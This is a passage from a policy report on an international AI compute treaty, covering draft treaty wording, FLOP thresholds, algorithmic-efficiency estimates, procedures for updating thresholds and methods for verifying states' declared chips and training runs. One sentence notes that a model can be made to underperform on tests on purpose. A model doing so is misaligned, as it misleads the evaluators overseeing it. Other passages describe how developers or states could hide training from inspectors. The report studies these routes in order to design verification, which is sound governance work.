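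Test results can also be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues report an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model which fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer exam questions about viruses without being able to help an amateur grow one. A capability trigger would therefore lead to long disputes over what a score means, just when the company wants to release its product.

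Before training, the planned FLOP total is almost the only thing an outsider can ask for and later compare with records. After training, capability tests are more informative. A reasonable agreement would use the planned total to decide which developers must run the tests, and would let an authority include a smaller model if its test results look like those of the large ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest also using broad tests to show when a given level of performance has come to require less compute, so that the parties know the threshold needs to change.

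### Sample wording

The following article is for a treaty with a regulated threshold and no ban.

1. A developer is any person or body that directs the training of an AI model and decides how to use the result.
2. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, on whole or decimal numbers of any length, that go into a model. It includes pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, and the production of artificial training data. It excludes runs that contribute neither parameters nor data to the model.
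3. A developer that starts from an existing model shall add that model's training compute to its own. Paragraphs 5 and 6 apply to it only if its own share exceeds one tenth of the threshold.
4. A model that learns mainly from the outputs of another model above the threshold counts as above the threshold if its own training compute exceeds 10²³ operations.
5. Each Party shall require every developer that has its seat in the Party's territory, or uses a data centre there, to notify the national authority 30 days before any training that the developer expects to take a model above the threshold. A developer that crosses the threshold unexpectedly shall notify the authority within 14 days. Every such developer shall report the final total within 30 days of the end of training.
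6. The authority shall ensure that the developer tests the model for the capabilities in the technical annex before putting it to use, inside or outside its own organisation. Crossing the threshold does not establish that a model is dangerous.
7. The authority may apply paragraph 6 to a model below the threshold if there is evidence that its capabilities match those of models above it.
8. The technical annex sets the threshold, initially 10²⁶ operations, along with the methods of estimation and the margin of error. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold by less than that margin shall treat the model as above it.

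A threshold of 10²⁶ is politically easier to adopt because the largest American developers already have to calculate their compute against it for California. But it is too high to cover the example model, DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, so models like these can be covered only through paragraph 7. Because that paragraph uses the word "may", a government that is proud of its national champion might never apply it. Replacing "may" with "shall" would help, but the parties would then have to agree on which test results count as a match, and that could take longer than agreeing on the rest of the article.

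Because paragraph 4 says "mainly", a developer could mix the teacher's output with an equal amount of web text and claim to be outside the rule. A developer may also not know whether its teacher is above the threshold unless the authority publishes a list of the models that are, and the United States might well refuse to publish one. A delegation that expects these problems could drop paragraph 4 and rely on paragraph 7 for distilled models.

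Under paragraph 8, a wide margin of error captures some models that are actually below the threshold, while a narrow one requires more precision than some developers can achieve. With a 30% margin, any estimate above 7 × 10²⁵ operations would count as crossing the threshold. Developers will aim for 6.9 × 10²⁵ and try to make up the lost performance by having models reason for longer when they are used, which the article doesn't cover.

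Paragraph 6 leaves out dangers that arise during training, when a model under reinforcement learning may already be running programs on real computers. Testing the model earlier, at some fraction of the planned compute, would cover part of this period. Companies would object to interrupting training, but they already save copies of a model at intervals and could test a copy while training continues.

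The article also does not mention defence. Under paragraphs 1 and 5, a ministry that trains a targeting system is a developer like any other, and the governments with the largest armies will ask for an exemption. If the other governments grant it, they should at least base it on which organisation directs the training rather than on the declared purpose, which a company can quickly change.

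## Keeping the threshold up to date after adoption

A threshold goes out of date in two ways. Developers learn to get the same ability from less compute, so capable models fall below the threshold unless it is lowered. The largest developers also use more compute every year, so more models exceed it unless it is raised. Drafters therefore need a procedure that can move the threshold in either direction.

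### How fast the compute for a given ability falls

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency improves threefold a year, what took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start takes

10²⁶ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

four years later. At sixfold a year it takes about 8 × 10²².

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six.

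Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure by a different route. They combined 38 tests into one scale of ability and placed 179 models on it. Within a family of models that a developer trained by the same recipe, they measured how much ability rises with compute (a slope they call k, which averaged 0.168). They then calculated how much the best models improved each year beyond what their extra compute would explain, which was 0.297 points. Dividing the yearly gain by the slope and undoing the logarithm gives the efficiency factor:

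exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times a year.

The slope is the weak point because it is based on three families of Meta's Llama models. The estimate is four times a year using Llama 2 alone and twenty using Llama 3.1 alone. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50.

Other recent estimates are higher still. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year once training after pre-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and warns that the guess might change from day to day. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute behind the strictest draft treaty, fits a line through the models of 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, and gets 16- to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI distrusts this kind of line because it usually passes through only a handful of models,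 and because the method has occasionally produced rates as absurd as 30,000-fold a year.

The choice of rate makes a large difference over four years. The last column below uses the chips from the earlier examples (10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days). It takes about 32,000 of them to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Efficiency gain per year | Whose figure | Compute for the same ability after four years | Chips needed for 90 days |
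|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end for Epoch AI and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,000 |
| 3 times | The 2024 study, rounded | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 400 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 8 × 10²² FLOP | 25 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess | 10²² FLOP | 3 |
| 50 times | High end for Epoch AI and Ho and colleagues | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1, for half a day |

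The last row is not a reliable forecast, because a rate measured on large models over a year or two may not continue for four, and it may not hold for small training runs at all. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that a few design changes account for most of the historical gain in efficiency, and that these changes help large runs much more than small ones. It estimates a total gain of about 3,360 times over a decade at the largest scales, but perhaps only 20 times for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. The paper's experiments were tiny, and Epoch AI points out that the researchers had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude.

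The other likely source of the gains is better data, including text written by larger models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the ability of the larger model it learned from, with 3% of the compute. Such savings require someone to train the larger model first, so an international ban on large runs might also slow the fall in the compute that small runs need. This is a guess, and a drafter who relied on it would be taking a considerable risk. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that holding progress back for more than a few months would probably also require some restrictions on AI research. To check compliance, it proposes measures that include tracking researchers and interviewing them about their work, which few delegations would want to defend at home.

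### How many models cross a fixed line

Training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, it grows 625-fold in four years. Growth may have slowed recently, since Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that models' abilities had improved over the previous year without much increase in training compute.

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will exceed fixed compute thresholds given such growth. It projects the world's total AI compute, assigns 30 to 40% of it to training models for release, and divides that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Its median forecast is 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148 for 2028. For the EU's threshold of 10²⁵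 FLOP, the 2028 forecast is 165 models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The two forecasts agree well, but both extrapolate from Epoch AI's database, so they could share its errors.

A regulator with twenty staff can read 24 safety reports properly but not 200, and most of the 200 models would be ordinary by then. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after better models exist. Kumar and Manning leave open whether risk depends on the absolute amount of compute or on how close a model is to the frontier. Both probably matter, because known dangers arise at a fixed level of ability, while unknown ones are most likely in models more capable than any that people have used before.

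### Four procedures for changing the number

Governments have found ways in several fields to change the numbers in a treaty without waiting years for states to ratify an amendment. For AI, Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for reviewing the threshold range from a yearly meeting in Geneva to a revision every couple of months.

Under the Montreal Protocol, a party that wants to tighten a limit on an ozone-destroying chemical sends a proposed adjustment to the secretariat, which circulates it at least six months before the parties meet. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, if they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Six months after the UN formally notifies the parties, the new limit binds all of them, including any that voted against it. A party that can't accept the limit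 has to leave the Protocol.

In March 2007 several governments proposed an earlier end to HCFCs, a family of chemicals used in refrigeration. That September, the parties agreed to bring the phase-out forward by about ten years, and the change took effect in May 2008, 14 months after the proposals. This adjustment procedure covers only chemicals the Protocol already lists. In June 1990 the parties adopted faster cuts for listed chemicals along with an amendment adding new ones. The cuts bound all parties by March 1991, while the amendment took effect in August 1992 and bound only the states that had ratified it. A compute treaty could likewise let the parties adjust the FLOP figure without ratification but require ratification before they regulate something new, such as inference.

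The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to its annexes, which include the lists of chemicals that inspectors monitor. After a state submits a proposal, the 41-member Executive Council has 90 days to recommend for or against it. If the Council is in favour and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and binds all parties 180 days later. If any party objects, the full conference decides and can do so by a two-thirds vote, and no state can opt out of the result.

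In October 2018, after the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury that year, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding the nerve agents known as Novichoks to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of controlled chemicals. The treaty's Executive Council backed the proposal in January 2019, but Russia, which had a rival proposal, objected. The conference of member states adopted revised versions of both in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020, 20 months after the three countries submitted theirs.

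Some maritime treaties can be updated by tacit acceptance, which means that silence counts as consent. Under the main convention on pollution from ships, two thirds of the parties voting can adopt a technical change, and governments then have at least ten months to object. The change fails only if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party except those that objected. Governments invented this procedure because the older one required states to accept each change explicitly, and too few got round to it. As a result, several sets of amendments to a 1960 treaty on safety at sea never took effect.

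In July 2011 the parties adopted energy-efficiency standards for new ships by 49 votes to 5, with China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia among those against. The standards took effect in January 2013, just under 18 months later.

**Delegated acts in the European Union.** The AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10²⁵ figure when better algorithms or hardware make it obsolete. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the new text itself. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to veto it, or six if they extend the period. If neither does, the change binds all member states. The Commission's power lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

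The threshold has not changed since the Act set it in 2024, so the best evidence of how quickly it could be updated comes from a related law. The Commission updates the EU's export-control list by the same method, though with a two-month veto period. On 8 September 2025 it adopted a version that added advanced computing chips, which took effect about ten weeks later, on 15 November, but had taken longer than that to prepare.

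| Procedure | Who can stop a change | Opt-out for a single state | Time in the example | Growth of the largest training run in that time, at fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Just over a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries | No | 14 months | 7 times |
| Chemical Weapons Convention annex | Just over a third at the conference, after an objection | No | 20 months | 15 times |
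| Tacit acceptance | A third of the parties, or half the tonnage | Yes | 18 months from adoption | 10 times |
| EU delegated act | Parliament or the Council | No | 10 weeks from adoption | 1.4 times |

Only the European procedure keeps up with the technology, and it depends on an executive body that already has lawmaking powers from the member states. The UN has no comparable body. A compute treaty could still be faster than the other three, because much of their delay comes from notice periods that the negotiators chose. Shipyards need years to redesign a ship, but a developer can comply with a new reporting threshold within a few months of learning about it.

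### Four designs over the same four years

Suppose a treaty takes effect with a regulated threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, when the largest known training run has used 10²⁷. Over the next four years, efficiency improves threefold a year and the largest run grows fivefold a year. A developer can then use 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match a model that took 10²⁶ when the treaty began, and the largest run uses about 6 × 10²⁹.

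With *a fixed number*, the threshold stays at 10²⁶. It ends up about 80 times too high to catch a model with the ability that worried the negotiators, but about 6,000 times below the largest run, so it probably covers well over 200 models. A fixed number is easy to understand and needs no further meetings. It suits a light duty, such as filling in a form, where a good deal of error is acceptable.

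With *an annex changed by vote*, the threshold's accuracy depends on when the parties act. Suppose they propose a new figure after two years, based on the evidence at that time, and need 18 months to bring it into force. The threshold falls to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the middle of the fourth year, and by the end of that year it is nine times too high. The parties can do better by adopting dated steps, as the ozone negotiators did with their cuts. One vote could set the threshold at 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the end of the first year, then 1.1 × 10²⁵, 3.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁴ for the ends of the next three. If efficiency actually improved sixfold a year, the last step would be 16 times too high, and if it only doubled each year, five times too low. Those errors are smaller than the errors of a fixed threshold, and the parties can correct them later.

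Below a certain point, lowering the threshold mostly burdens honest developers, because evaders become hard to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as a threshold falls, detecting hidden data centres is the first part of enforcement to fail. Satellites reliably pick out sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 advanced chips, which is enough for 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Reaching 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time takes only 400 chips, which would fit in an ordinary building.

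With *a formula tied to the largest known runs*, the treaty might cover any model that uses at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. The threshold rises from 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP without a vote. Kumar and Manning tested this kind of rule and found that it would cover a steady number of new models, with a median of 14 to 16 a year through 2028. But one company's enormous run would raise the threshold and exempt all its smaller rivals. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the fourth year would be as capable as one that would have needed 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP at the start, yet its developer would have no duties under the treaty.

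The formula also requires knowing the size of the largest run. Epoch AI has listed 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP but rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision. When developers don't disclose enough, it often infers compute from test scores, and in trials on models of known size, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put the starting threshold anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer near the threshold would contest it.

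Under *a number combined with capability tests*, models above 10²⁶ FLOP are covered automatically. Developers of smaller models, down to 10²⁴, must run a short set of standard tests, and the full duties apply if a model scores as well as those that crossed 10²⁶ when the treaty began. In the fourth year, the model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is just large enough to be caught this way. With sixfold annual gains, the equivalent model needs only 8 × 10²² FLOP, so it is not covered unless the authority designates it on other evidence. The authority can also reduce the duties on a large model if the tests show that its capabilities are ordinary.

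This design needs the most work. Epoch AI had counted at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP by May 2025, so the number above 10²⁴ by 2030 would probably reach many hundreds. Companies can also tune a model to the tests or make it underperform on purpose, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

| Design | Threshold after four years | Catches a model that matches the original with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP? | Approximate workload |
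|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 10²⁶ FLOP | No | Over 200 models in total |
| Annex, one late vote | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No | More than under the fixed number |
| Annex, dated steps | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes, barely | Many hundreds in total |
| Formula, a tenth of the largest run | 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | No | About 15 new models a year |
| Number with capability tests | 10²⁶ FLOP, with tests from 10²⁴ | Yes, if the tests work | Over 200 in full, many hundreds briefly |

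Of these options, combining the threshold with tests best suits a treaty meant to last, and the figures should be in an annex that the parties can change by vote. The formula could also set a second, higher threshold. States could apply the heaviest duties, such as outside evaluation before release, to the fifteen or so models nearest the frontier each year, and lighter duties to every model that reaches the fixed level of ability.

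### The objection that nobody ratified the new number

A parliament that approves a duty at 10²⁶ FLOP hasn't agreed to a later cut to 10²⁴, which might bring in dozens more of its companies. Delegates from countries with strong legislatures will raise this objection, and American delegates can cite case law. In 2006 a US appeals court declined to enforce a later decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties on the pesticide methyl bromide, partly because treating such decisions as law would raise constitutional doubts about giving lawmaking power to an international body. That decision concerned exemptions and was not a formal adjustment. In October 2025, after heavy American pressure, governments voted 57 to 49 to delay a carbon price on shipping by a year. The United States had also objected to adopting the price by tacit acceptance.

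States that ratify a compute treaty accept the procedure for changing the threshold along with the threshold itself. Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, including its adjustment clause. But the parties have always made adjustments by consensus, so no government has yet had to accept a limit it voted against. A compute treaty with a real prospect of outvoting Washington or Beijing would be harder to agree on, and it needs some protection for the minority.

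*An opt-out* is the most familiar protection, but it lets the states that matter most reject changes. Norway objected to the 1982 ban on commercial whaling and later resumed whaling. Little would change if fifty small states opted out of a new compute threshold, but if the United States did, most of the known compute would remain under the old one. An opt-out is still worth including if the United States would otherwise never join. A state that objects should stay bound by the previous threshold and have to publish its reasons.

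*A limit on the size of a change* has smaller drawbacks. The treaty could forbid the parties to move the threshold by more than a factor of ten in two years. That would be enough for threefold yearly gains, which require a factor of nine over that period. Sixfold gains require a factor of 36, so the limit would slow the parties down just when they most needed speed. They could allow a larger change by consensus.

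*An expiry date* on the threshold assures skeptical parliaments that a mistake will not last. But if the duty disappears when the date passes, any group able to block a vote can end the treaty's main rule by waiting. Blocking achieves much less if the previous threshold returns instead.

### Noticing that a threshold has stopped working

The most direct sign that the threshold is out of date is a model trained with far less compute than the threshold that performs as well as models above it did when the parties set it. Each year, a technical group could publish the smallest amount of training compute known to have produced that level of performance. If that amount falls below a tenth of the threshold, the threshold needs review. A second useful figure is the share of the twenty most capable models that the threshold covers.

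Declared compute totals may also cluster just below the threshold, as taxpayers' incomes do just below a higher tax bracket. This would suggest that developers are designing models to avoid the rule. But if the authority examines a hundred models and finds nothing of concern in ninety-five, the threshold is too low for the duties attached to it.

A sudden acceleration is harder to spot in time. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their scale of ability could reveal a doubling in the speed of progress. It usually detected one within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the runs with no acceleration. That is reliable enough to justify calling a meeting, but far too unreliable to change a legal threshold automatically. *The Closing Window* argues that no reliable indicator exists before a point of no return, so governments should act early. This is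 a fair argument for generous margins, but it gives the parties no way to choose a number.

### An updating clause

These paragraphs could follow the sample article in the previous section.

1. The technical annex sets the threshold and lists reference models, whose test results define the level of capability that the threshold is meant to cover.
2. Any Party may propose a new threshold. The secretariat shall circulate the proposal within 14 days, with the technical group's evidence.
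3. The Parties shall decide within 90 days, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two thirds of those voting, including [a majority of the Parties that host large data centres].
4. The new threshold binds every Party 90 days after its adoption, except a Party that objects in writing within 60 days and publishes its reasons. That Party remains bound by the previous threshold.
5. No decision by vote may change the threshold by more than a factor of ten within 24 months. A decision under this article may not alter the duties of developers.
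6. A new threshold lapses after three years unless the Parties renew it, and the previous one then applies again.
7. The Parties shall meet within 60 days if the technical group reports that a model trained with less than a tenth of the threshold matches the reference models, or that the threshold covers fewer than 16 of the 20 most capable models.

This process takes a little over six months from proposal to effect, during which the largest training run would grow by a factor of about 2.4. The bracketed text in paragraph 3 is the most likely to be disputed. Weighting votes by compute, as the maritime rule weights objections by tonnage, would give a veto to the United States but not to China. Giving all countries that host data centres equal votes would let a group of mid-sized hosts outvote both. The negotiators may end up requiring the consent of the two largest hosts, which is unattractive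 on paper, but a threshold that neither of them accepts would apply to very little compute.

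## Checking what states declare about their compute

A compute treaty would require developers to report to their own government, and other governments would want to know whether that government had passed on honest figures. Under arms control treaties, each state makes a declaration, a formal report of what it has. Someone else then does the verification, checking the declaration and looking for anything missing from it. Proposals for an international body to do this for compute draw heavily on nuclear and chemical weapons inspections.

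### What a secretariat can check from its office

Suppose a state that has joined a compute treaty declares 60,000 AI chips in three data centres, which hold 40,000, 15,000 and 5,000. It gives the addresses, chip models and serial numbers. It also reports the 40,000-chip training run from the earlier examples, whose compute is just above the treaty's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The treaty's secretariat starts by adding up what manufacturers have shipped to the country. If the total is 66,000 chips, 6,000 are missing from the declaration. Real records would allow this comparison for most chips. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them through public information. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. It is harder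 to find out which building the chips are in. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, has located sites housing about 15% of the chips.

The gap of 6,000 may have an innocent explanation, since US export filings record how many chips a customer has received over the years, not how many it still has (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Their guide for American officials, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rates tracing shipping documents as low in effectiveness because companies can forge papers and hide behind obscure ownership structures.

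The gap is a bookkeeping question under a treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but an emergency under the strictest draft treaty, which would ban training at 10²⁴. At 40% utilisation, 6,000 chips would need about 16 months to reach the higher threshold but less than five days to reach the lower one.

Electricity use and satellite images provide a second check. A site with 40,000 chips should draw roughly 40 megawatts, so utility records showing 60 megawatts would need explaining. The cooling equipment visible in satellite images should also match the declared size. But a steady load of this size could equally come from a cryptocurrency mine or a smelter.

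### What inspectors can establish on site

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine three things a government might want to verify about another: where its AI chips are, whether a known data centre is carrying out a large training run, and whether the results of tests on a model are authentic. They assume that a well-resourced state is trying to cheat, which is a much harder case than a company trying to avoid paperwork. Scher later co-wrote the strictest of the draft treaties.

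**Locating the chips** requires access more than new technology. Inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips, compare serial numbers with the declaration, and install cameras to detect any chips being removed. Governments could begin this immediately, and Ansari also rates physical inspection as deployable today. Reading labels is not enough, though. A 2026 American indictment alleges that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro sent servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment runs.

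Between visits, a chip could prove roughly where it is by answering coded messages from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is near. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald think the method could be in use within about a year. It reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, and it depends on a secret key inside each chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location, so the method is better suited to catching smugglers than a state with good laboratories. A cruder check is to ask the owner, at short notice, to send back a few chips chosen at random.

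**Ruling out a large training run** is harder, because a count of the chips shows only what a site could have computed. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator logs what every chip did and inspectors confirm enough of the log that the remaining chip time is too short for a violation. The 40,000-chip site can perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. A hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a fifth of that, so inspectors could rule one out by accounting for a little over 80% of the year's chip time. They would have to account for 98% with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and 99.8% with 10²⁴. In practice they would need to account for even more, since unexplained time at several sites can add up to one large run.

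The most direct way to confirm a log entry is to repeat part of the work on another computer and compare the results. This requires the developer's model and data, so the second computer has to be in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Sensors outside the chip would reveal less to inspectors. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports a test in which a sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia chip recorded 23.4 hours of current. Earlier detectors were trained on examples of forbidden training and did less well against some disguises missing from those examples. Kimpson's detector was trained only on permitted work and flagged anything that did not resemble it. It caught all 188 scored episodes of training mixed in with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds,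 and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The detector depends on an accurate baseline, the recording of permitted work. If inspectors forget to record a permitted activity, the alarm sounds almost constantly whenever that activity occurs, so they soon notice the omission. But if the operator corrupts the baseline, the detector can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Kimpson used a small model and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. If the rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours held for each of 40,000 chips, the site would produce more than 100,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before acting on any of them.

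A single meter for the whole site would be much simpler to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the power a data centre draws and finds that training adds a regular rhythm, which answering users' questions does not. But the site's electrical equipment can suppress that rhythm before it reaches the meter.

Inspectors could also limit or record the data that moves between chips. Scher and Thiergart like the idea of dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with links between groups that are fast enough to deliver text answers but too slow for efficient training. Ansari reports doubts about how long this would work, because newer training methods need far less communication. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a device that records all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The device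 would make it harder to take a secretly trained model out of the building, though it would not directly prevent the training. Others would still have to guard the site against secret transmitters and check the recorded data, both of which are large jobs.

**Authenticating test results** means making sure that the model a developer submits for testing is the one it uses. Some recent chips have a protected area that can run a test approved by both sides without showing the model to the inspectors or the test questions to the developer. Inspectors could then check that the model in use matches the one tested. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the available versions of this feature did not yet work across many chips at once, which the largest models require. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand an attack by a capable state.

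### Six layers, and which of them exist

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) organises these methods into a system. For declared compute, verifiers need to confirm that the state's models were produced as claimed and have the required properties. For undeclared compute, they need to account for all use of known data centres and establish that there are no hidden ones. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected.

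| Layer | How it would catch a violation | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The chip keeps a trustworthy log of its work | Some features are on sale; versions secure enough for a treaty need years of research |
| Network taps | Devices record the data that chips exchange and compare it with declared work | Designs exist; analysis of the data is unsolved |
| Sensors outside chips | Measurements such as power use reveal undeclared work | Promising tests on individual chips; no trusted site for repeating work |
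| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Usable now |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | In use, but other states can't easily check the evidence |

The layers that are ready depend on people, and Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. These layers can also fail together, because a security service that can frighten one engineer out of reporting a secret project can also coach her colleagues for their interviews. The technical layers are therefore most valuable in the countries where the human ones are weakest.

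Baker and colleagues' working paper, which had not yet been formally peer reviewed, considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. For such projects, they found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. They recommend pilot programmes and "red teaming", in which experts try to defeat a system before anyone relies on it. The seismologists' trials served a similar purpose for the nuclear test ban.

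Ansari rates 20 hardware methods and finds that domestic regulators can already use most of what they need, such as cloud companies' billing records and identity checks on customers, but that the methods a treaty needs most are the least developed. He cites an estimate that secure on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, and secret projects may be further along. Still, a treaty that depended on such chip features could hardly work before the early 2030s.

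Chips already in use would mostly lack the new features. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that this is tolerable because the share of unmonitored chips shrinks as new ones arrive. If world capacity kept growing 3.3 times a year, as Stanford HAI reports it has since 2022, today's chips would make up less than 1% of the total after four years. But they would still be as fast as they are now. Together they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four hours, so a small part of the old stock would be enough for a very large run. Inspectors would therefore have to keep counting old chips by hand for years.

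### The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief

Diplomats who want a UN source can cite *Verification of Frontier AI*, a six-page brief from June 2025 by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of scientists who advise the Secretary-General. The Board calls compute one of the most promising areas for verifying what AI developers do, for much the same reasons as Sastry and colleagues. It adds that companies in other industries already act as verifiers. For example, airlines check passenger lists and banks check customers' identities.

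The Board describes a reporting system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company that rents out the chips confirms that the notice exists before granting access. The Board considers this technically feasible but does not address the politics. The system is weaker when developers own their data centres, as several of the largest do. When Google trains a model on its own chips, no separate provider can check for the notice.

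The brief describes several obstacles to verification. Rival states would have to audit hardware and software together before they could trust that neither contained a backdoor. Smugglers could divert or alter chips before installation, and developers could rent capacity in a country outside the system. Even the number and location of a state's chips could reveal strategic information. For verification built into chips, the experts' estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The Board therefore suggests starting with self-reporting and records that are hard to falsify. For the most sensitive work, it mentions neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard jointly.

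These conclusions are the scientists' own. A disclaimer on the first page states that the views "do not necessarily reflect those of the United Nations", and a second disclaimer covers the recommendations. A delegate can cite the brief as expert advice, but not as UN policy or as something member states have agreed to.

### How the work grows as the threshold falls

The number of sites to watch depends on how few chips are enough to break the rule. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, 1,000 chips take

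10²⁵ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 25 million seconds, or about 289 days,

to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Sixteen chips reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. A treaty with the higher figure can concentrate on large and medium-sized data centres, while one with the lower figure has to consider a few servers in a university basement.

The table below combines this arithmetic with estimates of the world's data centres that Koopmanschap and Barten take from a 2023 study.

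| Chips at one site | Approximate power | Time to reach a threshold | Data centres with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 10²⁵ FLOP in 289 days | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 10²³ FLOP in 29 days | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| 16 | Under 0.1 megawatts | 10²² FLOP in 18 days | No estimate |

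Most of these data centres contain few or no AI chips, but inspectors would have to establish that. The counts are also old, and probably too low for the largest sites. They still show that each tenfold cut in the threshold number of chips adds thousands of buildings, which look more and more like ordinary offices. By contrast, Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring declared chips stays manageable at lower thresholds, though it costs more.

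### What nuclear and chemical inspectors have achieved

The usual models for a compute inspectorate are the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention.

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards, its term for inspections and related checks, in 190 states. It carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023. The agency employs roughly 2,500 people in total and spends around €150 million a year on safeguards.

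The OPCW is much smaller, with about 500 staff. *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, an encyclopedia entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives its 2020 budget as €71 million. Before the pandemic, its inspectors made 241 visits a year to chemical plants. According to *Agenda Item 13* (2025), by the Indian delegation to the OPCW, the organisation planned 210 visits for 2026 and 241 for 2027, with no budget increase, even for inflation. At 241 visits a year, visiting 10,000 data centres once each would take more than 40 years.

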